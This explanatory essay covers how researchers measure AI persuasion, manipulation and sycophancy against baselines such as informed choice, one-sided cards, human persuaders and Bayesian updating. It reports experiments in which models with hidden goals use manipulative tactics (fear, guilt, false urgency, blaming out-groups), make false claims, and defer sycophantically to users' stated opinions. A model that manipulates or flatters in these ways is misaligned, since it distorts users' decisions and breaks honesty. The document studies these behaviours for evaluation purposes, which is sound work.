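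Goldin and Reck tried several ways to infer the preferences of people whose choices depend on the default, using records from a large American firm. The firm at first let new employees opt in to its pension plan, and later enrolled them unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1% under the first policy and 85.9% under the second. Adding the 49.1% who opted in to the 14.1% who opted out gives an estimate that 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either policy. Of those, 77.7% preferred to join.

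For the remaining 36.8% of employees, who are swayed by the default, the estimate depends on the model. One model assumes that employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same preferences whether or not the default sways them, which implies that 71% of the swayed employees wanted to join. Another assumes that people follow the default when they have little at stake, which implies 56%.

Researchers could find out what some of these people want by randomly giving some participants better conditions for deciding, such as more time. Suppose that with an extra day to think, acceptance of the identity-theft plan fell from 41.9% to 31.9% under pressure and rose from 11.3% to 13.3% on the plain screen. The inconsistent group would shrink from 30.6% to 18.6%, so 12% of people would have become consistent. The 2-point rise on the plain screen would represent those in the 12% who want the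 plan, or one in six of them. This assumes that the extra day makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change what suits them. The preferences of the remaining 18.6% would still be unknown.

### Asking people afterwards

The last method is to ask people later whether they stand by their choice, or to let them reverse it. Salvi and colleagues, for example, let e-book readers change their choice after learning which titles were sponsored. The method assumes that the later judgment is better informed than the earlier one, and that neither the original influence nor the new situation distorts it.

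Counting the people who reverse a choice once they are informed will tend to understate how many would have chosen differently if informed from the start. Even if cancelling takes no effort, having something changes how people value it. Infante and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which the typical student who had been given a coffee mug wanted $7.12 to give it up, while the typical student choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. A shopper might likewise keep a warranty that she would not have picked if she had been informed before buying.

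Contentment is not much better as evidence. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which Mary's default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover. She prefers it and doesn't want to switch. If the default were instead an expensive plan with better cover, she would be just as happy with that. Mary would report being satisfied under either default, so a survey could not show which plan she would choose if informed. And if an influence has changed what people want, their later approval may be one of its effects.

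People's efforts to restrain themselves can reveal more than their survey answers. The economist Robert Sugden suggests looking at how many online gamblers use a "panic button" that locks them out of their accounts for a fixed period. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers locked about 3,000 accounts a week this way, or one in 900. Those gamblers clearly wanted a limit, but the figure excludes anyone who would welcome one and never gets round to pressing the button, so it is a poor estimate of how many people regret their gambling.

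### Is there always an informed choice to find?

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to reconstruct what people would choose under those conditions "preference purification". They argue that economists who attempt this picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of human psychology, whose preferences would appear if we could remove the shell. In their view, economists have simply assumed that this inner agent exists and has consistent preferences.

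Their main example is Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, along with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing every published fact. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But those facts may not settle which option is better overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent one, so his choice may depend on the display just as Joe's does.

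Real people's choices among familiar foods can also depend on when they choose. Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than after lunch. Everyone knows what an apple and a Mars bar are like, so it's hard to see what further information would show which of the two choices reflected a worker's real preference.

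If Infante and colleagues are right, some of the 30.6% who accepted the identity-theft plan only under pressure may have no informed choice for researchers to discover. Goldin and Reck allow for this possibility. They write that for anyone who believes inconsistent choosers have no preference worth counting, the calculation covers only the consistent ones.

In defense of these methods, *Behavioral Welfare Economics* points out that Bernheim and Rangel's approach defines welfare directly by what people choose, without assuming hidden objectives that nobody can verify. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but it gives no verdict when choices depend on how the options are presented, which is when people argue about distortion. Discarding "suspect" choices would produce more verdicts, but Infante and colleagues regard that as another form of purification.

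*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Economists could then ask what coherent preferences would look like for Joe, without assuming that he has a perfect reasoner inside him. This answers the complaint about psychology well, but it doesn't tell us which snack Joe should have, because always preferring cake is as coherent as always preferring fruit.

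The most practical reply is to use informed choice only where the facts can settle the matter. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are fairly uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, customers presumably want to pay less for the same amount, so those who pick a more expensive tariff have made a mistake. The headache tablet case is almost as clear. The laptop warranty is harder because one shopper may reasonably pay more than another for peace of mind, but a shopper who thinks repairs cost three times what they do is still mistaken about the cost.

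### Can a fully informed self speak for you?

Some philosophers go further than the economists and define what is good for a person as roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the ways her life might go. She would have to grasp these imaginatively as well as intellectually. Her fully informed self is a kind of ideal adviser. Norlin (1995) summarises these "full-information accounts" in a review of an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati.

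Rosati doubts that this adviser has any authority over the person it advises. One of her reasons, as Beaulieu (1997) explains it, is that the accounts identify a person with their current motives, even though the person's ideals may conflict with those motives. For example, a greedy man may wish he were generous. If his adviser is the same man, just as greedy but much better informed, it will tell him how to get rich. He could reasonably reply that he hoped to become less greedy.

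Beaulieu responds by counting the man's ideals among his motives, so that the adviser takes his wish to be generous into account. That deals with the simplest version of the problem. But the man is still greedy, and more facts won't necessarily determine how much weight to give his greed and how much to give his ideals.

Learning about the options can also change the person who learns. If a young woman deciding whether to become a nun or a stockbroker vividly imagined both lives, and a hundred others, she might no longer have much in common with her former self. Her advice to that former self might be excellent, but it would be odd to call it what her former self would have chosen.

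These objections matter much less when a person needs only a few facts. A shopper who learns that a typical repair costs €200 is still recognisably the same person, so it makes sense to ask what she would do with that knowledge. A limited standard of information therefore works quite well for choices about warranties, loans and light bulbs. It works less well when someone asks an AI assistant whether to leave a marriage or a religion, because understanding the alternatives may change what sort of person they are.

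### Who decides which facts are relevant?

Under a limited standard, someone has to choose the facts, and that choice can change the verdict on the AI's influence. The 12 informed buyers in the warranty example knew about failure rates, repair costs and free cover. If the insurer chose the facts, it might add that customers without the warranty wait three weeks for a repair, and then 24 would buy. The assistant's 20 sales are too many by the first set of facts and too few by the second, although both sets are true.

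The informed choice in the light bulb experiment also depended on which facts the researchers supplied. Allcott and Taubinsky told people about energy costs because they wanted to measure mistakes about those costs. To measure mistakes about the quality of the light, they would have had to supply different facts, and might have found a different informed choice. Using experts doesn't avoid the problem because, as Bronnenberg and colleagues point out, part of a pharmacist's expertise is knowing which facts are relevant.

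As with control screens, the accusation can sometimes determine which facts to supply. If a shop is accused of exaggerating a product's failure rate, an experimenter can supply the true rate and nothing else. Researchers could also use the lists of material information in consumer law, which legislators wrote before any particular dispute arose. For a broader question, such as whether an assistant gives good advice about warranties, researchers could at least test several sets of facts and report how much the answer changes.

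Thaler and Sunstein write in *Nudge* that they aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden objects that the phrase shifts between two meanings. It can refer to the judgments of people who admit that they lack self-control, or to the judgments people would make if they were free of error. He says the second meaning again assumes an inner rational agent.

In *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) defends the phrase by separating different kinds of case. Some people know what they want and need help finding it, while others have a problem with self-control, like a student who wants to drink less but keeps giving in. Sugden accepts that the phrase makes sense for both, but he questions how common the student's problem is.

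The real disagreement is about people who would be content with either outcome. Sunstein gives the example of Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation. He will have it if the doctor emphasizes the benefits and refuse if the doctor emphasizes the risks, and either way he will believe he chose well. Sugden adds that Thomas might agree to the operation but, shortly before it begins, look at a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Since Thomas's judgment of what is best for him depends on the presentation, it can't determine which presentation the doctor should use.

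For cases like this, Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people typically select when they have to make an active choice. The second suggestion could help a hospital decide what to put in a leaflet, but it uses a population of patients as the reference instead of Thomas. Even if 80 out of 100 informed patients would have the operation, we still wouldn't know whether Thomas would.

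## What do AI persuasion evaluations compare the AI with?

Most AI persuasion evaluations measure how far an AI moves people from a baseline that is easy to observe, such as what people think after chatting about something else. They don't try to estimate what an informed person would think or choose, which is harder to observe. Evaluations use five comparisons, each to answer a different question.

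| The AI's effect compared with | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The person's own earlier answer | How much did this answer change, for whatever reason? |
| No message, or an unrelated chat | What did the persuasive conversation add to nothing? |
| Static text | What did talking add to reading? |
| A human persuader | What changes if an AI does the persuading instead of a person? |
| The same model without the persuasive instruction | What did the instruction add to an ordinary chat? |

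The easiest baseline is the person's own earlier answer, because researchers only have to ask the same question before and after the conversation. But people also change their answers because they have thought for longer or guessed what the researchers want. Asking only twice also doesn't show when a belief changed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) describes a platform that addresses this second problem by asking people for their beliefs repeatedly during the conversation.

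Larger experiments usually ask all participants for their views twice and add a control group, whose members either have no conversation or chat with an AI about an unrelated subject. Comparing against the unrelated chat also controls for any effect of spending ten minutes with a chatbot.

An AI's measured influence depends a lot on whether it is compared with nothing or with static text. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* involved 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. On average, the AI moved agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with having no persuasive conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 points (41%) more than reading a 200-word persuasive message from the same model. Those two figures imply that the conversation moved opinion by about 10 points compared with nothing, and the message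 by about 7.

The last comparison in the table isolates the effect of the persuasive instruction. Salvi and colleagues used this comparison in their e-book experiment, where the neutral chatbot worked the same way as the persuading one. Such comparisons are harder to find in research on political persuasion.

### Against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, then rated it again. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

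The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them returned for a second study after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them and practise against it.

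| AI compared with | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| An unrelated chat | about 13 |
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same AI, slowed to human speed and length | 4.2 |

The AI wins every comparison, but its advantage is three times as large in the first row as in the row for coached debaters. The first row is relevant to someone who would otherwise have heard nothing about the policy, while a campaign deciding whether to replace its staff needs the rows for people.

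The last row helps explain the others. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much material it can give a person.

The gap was wider in another of the experiments, where people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised 21.3 pence more per person and the professional fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more.

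Hackenburg and colleagues write that any benefit from persuasive AI "turns on the counterfactual". If the AI replaces campaign leaflets that are themselves selective or misleading, voters might end up better informed even if it makes many mistakes. No row in the table can show whether that happens, because the ratings measure which way people's views moved, not how well they understood the policy.

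### One-sided cards as the control

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest study aimed specifically at manipulation, used static text as its control. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. An earlier version of the results appeared in the model card, the document Google published about the model's capabilities and risks.

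Each participant took one of three tests. In the policy test, they gave their view of a national policy; in the finance test, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one; and in the health test, they chose between two invented food supplements. They answered once, learned more about the subject, and then answered again.

To learn more, about a third of the participants talked to a model with "explicit steering", which had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model with "non-explicit steering". It had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention manipulative techniques and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation. The control group read six cards on a screen.

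Participants then had two chances to act. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other involved money: donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, investing an extra bonus in the chosen funds, or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

The results are given as odds ratios. In the finance test, of the people who already leaned the explicitly steered model's way, 316 became much more committed and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same with the AI as with the cards.

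| Outcome | Policy: explicit / non-explicit | Finance: explicit / non-explicit | Health: explicit / non-explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

"Strengthened" means that people who were neutral or already leaned the AI's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Flipped" means that people who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The effect on money was statistically significant only in finance, and the effect on commitments in principle was significant only in policy.

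These ratios are easy to misread because the cards were one-sided too. To steer a participant towards the risky fund, the researchers showed them three statements praising it and three criticising the safe one. The ratios therefore measure what a conversation adds to one-sided information, not how far anyone ended up from an informed choice. If the cards and the AI had misled everybody to the same extent, every ratio in the table would be 1.

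How well the cards worked also matters. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The underlying counts look rather different:

| Share whose belief strengthened | Cards | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 47% | 56% | 55% |
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 42% |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 50% |

On this measure, both versions of the AI strengthened beliefs *least* often in finance. The finance ratio is so large because the finance cards had so little effect. If they had worked as well as the policy cards, the same 316 people would have produced a ratio of about 1.1 instead of 4.76. The shares are not a fair ranking either, since dividing money between funds is a different task from rating a policy. But they show that a ratio of this kind depends as much on the cards as on the AI.

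The odd result in health, where the non-explicitly steered model strengthened beliefs less than the cards did, probably has two causes. First, the health cards were unusually effective. They were written as reviews from a focus group, such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. Second, the model was unusually dull on health. Participants who talked to the non-explicitly steered version rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that its safety training on medical subjects made it stick closely to its script. Half of the people who talked to this version about health became more committed to their beliefs, compared with 58% of those who read the cards, so the ratio of 0.73 does not mean that the AI weakened people's beliefs.

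A group that received no information would have shown how much the cards themselves influenced people. Without one, a small difference between the AI and the cards could mean that the AI was harmless or that the cards were just as manipulative.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The DeepMind study also separates efficacy (how much an influence attempt changes people) from propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques). The researchers looked for eight techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (setting up an out-group and blaming it). At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses with explicit steering and 8.8% without.

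More than tripling the rate made little difference to the outcome. The odds ratios for flipped beliefs were 2.10 and 1.83, and the two versions of the AI did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. Within conversations, people were *less* likely to move the AI's way when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because it is already failing to persuade someone.

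The counts are also rough because another AI model made them. That model was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline cases.

Measuring propensity also requires a baseline, and for this the researchers included a model with no persuasive goal, though just in conversations with simulated people. That model was told only to help the simulated person reach a decision. It used a manipulative technique in 1.9% of its responses, compared with 22.3% for the non-explicitly steered model and 64.5% for the explicitly steered one. Testing it with real people too would have shown how much the steered models' hidden goal changed those people's beliefs.

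Evaluations that use only simulated people cost much less, but they rank models inconsistently. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same 15 models. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

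The tests also use different baselines. One compares a simulated person's intention to eat less meat at the start and end of a conversation. Another compares a model's rewritten text with the human original. A third counts the dollars a simulated target gives to a con artist, with no comparison. But Dementaviciute and colleagues found tentative signs that whether tests agreed depended more on the type of task than on the scoring. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, while tests of manipulation agreed with hardly any other tests.

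This is partly because some models refuse to manipulate. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, so a model could rank low because it refused or because it tried and failed. Refusals reduced the agreement between the tests by about a quarter. Scoring them as zero makes sense for predicting what a model will do as released, but leaving them out makes more sense for estimating what it could do if somebody bypassed its safeguards.

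Simulated people may not change their minds the way real people do. In Moore, ordinary simulated targets scored 64 on a measure of how closely their belief changes resembled those of humans, compared with 80 for a human reference. A purpose-built simulator scored 81, so better simulators are possible.

### Correcting an error or creating one

Much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other strategy the researchers tried. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite similar results from a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, in which AI agents persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

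Fact-checks rated 81% of the claims in the *Levers* experiments as accurate, but accuracy was lower in some of the most persuasive conditions. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it was 62% with the instruction to use facts and 78% with other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the added persuasion, because a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model that produces more claims also makes more mistakes.

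People are not good at noticing inaccurate claims. In the experiments with debaters and fundraisers, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

When an experiment compares a persuasive AI with an unrelated chat, we can't tell from the size of the effect whether people learned something true or came to believe something false. Suppose that people who have the unrelated chat give a proposed tax 50 out of 100, and people who talk to the AI give it 60, so the measured effect is 10 points. If a fair briefing would have brought them to 58, good information would have produced most of that effect anyway. If the briefing would have brought them to 45, the AI has left them 15 points above where good information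 would have.

Fact-checking the AI's claims helps only a little in judging whether it distorted people's beliefs. Twenty true statements can still mislead if they all favour one side, and a fact-check doesn't measure what people came to believe.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest remedy is to use questions with right answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gave people a ten-question quiz with two options per question and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others had a chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the rest.

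| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Here the baseline is the undisturbed choice, but because every answer is right or wrong, the results also show whether people moved towards the truth. Claude was better than the humans at both correcting errors and creating them. Its two figures average 68.8%, close to the score of people working alone, so opposite effects again nearly cancel out.

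As in the Listerine survey, measuring the effect requires subtracting the control group's wrong answers. About 45% of the time, quiz takers gave the wrong answer that Claude was promoting, but people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so Claude's net effect was about 15 percentage points.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people's final answers with both the correct answers and their own first answers. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an AI, and answered those five again. This design can show that a particular person gave up a correct answer, which a comparison between groups can't.

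The experiments also tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't find out, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they kept following the bad adviser. Jones and colleagues point out that in many fields people never get that kind of feedback.

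Accuracy scoring only works for questions with known answers. An evaluation could score people's beliefs about who would pay a tax and how much it would raise, but not their views on whether to support it.

### A group that hears both sides

For opinions and purchases, the most useful addition would be a group that receives balanced information. Researchers could use its average answer as an imperfect estimate of the informed answer, and see whether the AI moved people towards it or away from it. That estimate would still be much closer to an informed choice than the answers of people who had an unrelated chat or read one-sided cards.

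For each pair of funds, DeepMind's researchers prepared three arguments for and three against each fund, then showed each participant the six that favoured one of them. With most of the material already written, they could have had another group read all twelve.

Balanced cards would still be both fairer and less interactive than the persuasive AI. The GPT-4o results suggest that interactivity alone can add about 3 points. A second balanced group should therefore talk to the same model, instructed to give both sides and help the person decide. Comparing the two AIs would isolate the effect of one-sidedness, and comparing the balanced AI with the balanced cards would isolate the effect of conversation. The balanced AI should also make about as many claims as the persuasive one, since the number of claims seems to matter so much.

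Somebody has to decide what counts as a balanced briefing. Three arguments for each side is easy to check, but it would be a poor guide when nearly all the evidence supports one side. As with choosing the facts for an informed choice, there is no complete solution, but researchers could ask advocates of both sides to approve the briefing. Even an imperfect briefing would be better than controls that can't show whether people are better or worse informed.

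### Asking again later

A delayed follow-up shows whether an effect lasts once people have had time to think, check or hear the other side. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

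The control group has to answer again too, because opinions drift on their own over ten months. But even a well-controlled follow-up doesn't show whether the original change was an improvement. People forget true things as well as false ones, and a mistake is worse if it lasts. Researchers would learn more from a follow-up if they also scored accuracy, to see whether people keep their corrected answers longer than their new errors.

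### Telling people what the AI is doing

Researchers can also keep the AI the same but tell some people that it may be trying to influence them. Comparing these people with those who weren't told measures how much of the AI's influence depends on people not knowing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone towards risky decisions when they wanted help managing money. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, it displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also tagged each manipulative reply, which people could open to see the tactic and the hidden motive.

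People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. Secrecy therefore accounts for about 12 of the 15.3 points, or 78%.

The 12-point difference is more reliable than either figure behind it, because those figures compare people with their own earlier answers. Participants first rated eight statements, and the researchers offered them topics for which their belief and confidence were among the lowest. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people give them again, even if nothing has happened in between, and the AI was trying to move them in the same direction. Some of the 15.3 points, and possibly all of the 3.3, may therefore be drift. This drift should affect both groups about equally and so cancel out in the difference between them.

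DISARM also had an advantage that no real product would have, because it took its tags from the AI's own private plan for each reply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, two people agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them. The experiment also lasted a single session, so it can't show whether people would start to ignore the tags.

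Its main limitation is that every participant talked to a manipulative AI. People who reject bad advice after a warning may have become more discerning, or they may distrust everything the AI tells them. Which of these happens probably depends on how the warning is worded. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and a specific one that also revealed which answer this AI was told to promote. The general warning is just as true of an honest assistant, so it gives people a reason to doubt good advice as well as bad.

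To separate discernment from distrust, researchers could give the same warning to people talking to an honest AI. If those people also ignored good advice, some of DISARM's 12 points would reflect distrust.

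## What should a sycophantic answer be compared with?

In a persuasion evaluation, researchers usually decide which way the AI should push people. A sycophantic assistant pushes people towards what they already think, so it may influence them without changing their minds. Suppose a shopper tells an assistant that laptops like hers break all the time and that she wants the warranty. The assistant agrees, and she buys it. The answer was bad, but she would have made the same choice without the assistant. The harm, if there is any, is that nobody corrected her.

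So studies of sycophancy can measure how far the model's answer departs from a proper one, or how far the user's judgment departs from what it would have been without that answer. The shopper got a poor answer that didn't change her judgment. If the assistant had truthfully told her that only one in fifty of these laptops fails, she might have dropped the warranty, and then a faultless answer would have changed her judgment a lot.

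Researchers have compared sycophantic answers with at least five baselines: the correct answer, the same model's reply when the user's opinion is left out, its reply when somebody else holds that opinion, the belief a rational updater would reach, and what human advisers say.

### The correct answer

If a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees, the model is wrong, but the error alone isn't evidence of sycophancy, because the model might say the same to everyone. Accuracy scores also miss some sycophancy because, as *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) points out, these scores capture only switches to a wrong answer. A model that adopts whatever its users believe will score well as long as its users are right.

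Many questions also have no answer that anyone can check. One test in *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) uses 3,777 statements that contain unsupported assumptions, such as a user's claim that a man "just wants another reason to lecture me". The model must reply "agree" or "disagree", and agreeing counts as sycophantic. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, agreed with 50.3% of the statements, about what random answers would give. Some of the assumptions are presumably true, so this is not really an error rate. For most of the statements, the best reply would be that the model can't tell, but the format doesn't allow that.

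### The same model without the user's opinion

Researchers can measure sycophancy without knowing the correct answer by asking the model the same question with and without the user's opinion. Atwell and colleagues did this for questions about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. They asked each model for a probability and measured how far the probability moved towards the user's view.

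Some movement toward the user's opinion may be reasonable, because an opinion can be evidence. If a user who has met a customer says the customer will sign, a good adviser should become a little more confident of a sale. Atwell and colleagues therefore added a third version of each question, in which the opinion came from a stranger with a common first name instead of from the user.

The table gives the average shifts in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. If a model starts at 50%, a shift of 0.40 moves it to about 60%, and a shift of 1.16 moves it to about 76%.

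| Model | No opinion → user's opinion | No opinion → stranger's opinion | Stranger's opinion → user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |

(The last two columns don't add up exactly to the first for every model.)

GPT-4o mini looks more sycophantic than Phi-4 if the baseline is the reply given when no opinion is stated, but much less sycophantic if the baseline is the reply to a stranger's opinion. About four-fifths of the shift in GPT-4o mini's answers occurs whether the opinion is the user's or a stranger's. The smallest Llama model's answers hardly change in response to a stranger's opinion but change a lot in response to the user's.

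The stranger is not a perfect control either. Atwell and colleagues suspect that mentioning only one person's opinion hints that the user shares it, in which case the baseline already contains some sycophancy and the comparison understates it. With real users, the comparison can also overstate sycophancy. They often know more than a stranger would about their own job or marriage, so a model that gives their opinions extra weight is not necessarily flattering them. In these tests, the user says little more than "I believe", which gives the model no reason to trust her more than the stranger.

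The choice between these two baselines can determine which remedy looks better. Atwell and colleagues retrained the smallest Llama model in two ways to make its probabilities more consistent. One method trained it on its own most consistent answers, and the other rewarded the more consistent of two candidate answers.

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | No opinion → user's opinion | Stranger's opinion → user's opinion |
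|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Trained on consistent examples | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Training on examples removed about 90% of the sycophancy when the baseline was the model's answer after hearing a stranger's opinion. It removed only a third when the baseline was the answer given with no opinion, slightly less than the other method did. The results differ mainly because training also made the model's answers shift more towards a stranger's opinion, from −0.04 to 0.66.

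### What a rational updater would believe

These comparisons show how much a model's answer changes, but not whether the new answer is reasonable. BASIL (Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs) addresses this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The method uses the model's own probabilities, so it works without knowledge of what actually happened.

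Suppose the question is whether a customer will sign a contract, and the evidence is that she has asked about delivery dates.

1. The researchers ask the model how likely she is to sign, before mentioning the evidence. It says 0.5.
2. They ask how likely she would be to enquire about delivery if she were going to sign, and if she were not. It says 0.7 and 0.3.
3. They apply Bayes' rule to these answers: (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7. This is the rational belief, given what the model has already said.
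4. They ask the model directly how likely she is to sign, given the evidence. It says 0.7, so its error is 0.
5. They ask again, adding that the user believes she will sign. It says 0.9, so its error is 0.2.

To combine many questions, the researchers square each error, take the average and then take the square root. This is the root mean square error, or RMSE. They calculate it once for the answers with the user's opinion and once for the answers without it:

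ΔRMSE = RMSE(with the user's opinion) − RMSE(without it)

With only this question, the change is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, so the user's stated opinion made the model less rational. On a second question, the evidence again justifies 0.7, but the model gives 0.5 when the user states no opinion and 0.7 when the user states one.

| | Rational belief | Without the opinion | With the opinion | Error without | Error with |
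|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second question | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| RMSE | | | | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The model moved 0.2 towards the user on both questions, but the RMSE didn't change. On the second question, it had given the evidence too little weight, and deferring to the user happened to correct that.

The real tests showed a similar pattern. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion changed the RMSE by −0.012 overall, by +0.097 where the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and by −0.104 where it had underreacted. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as right for the wrong reason. The split is largely arithmetic, since a model that is already too confident can only get worse by becoming more confident. But it shows why a small overall change in RMSE is not evidence that users' opinions have little effect on a model.

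### How far should a user's opinion move the model?

In the example, the best answer after hearing the user's opinion may lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose users in this position predict a signature in 60% of the cases where the customer later signs and in 40% of the cases where she doesn't. Suppose also that their opinion rests on something other than the question about delivery, such as having met her. The evidence alone put the odds of signing at 7 to 3. The user's prediction that she will sign multiplies those odds by 60/40, which makes them 10.5 to 3, or a probability of about 0.78.

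So 0.08 of the model's movement was justified and 0.12 was excessive. To justify 0.9, users would have to be almost four times as likely to predict a signature when one was coming as when none was. If the user based her prediction only on the question about delivery, which the model had already taken into account, her opinion added nothing and the model should have stayed at 0.7.

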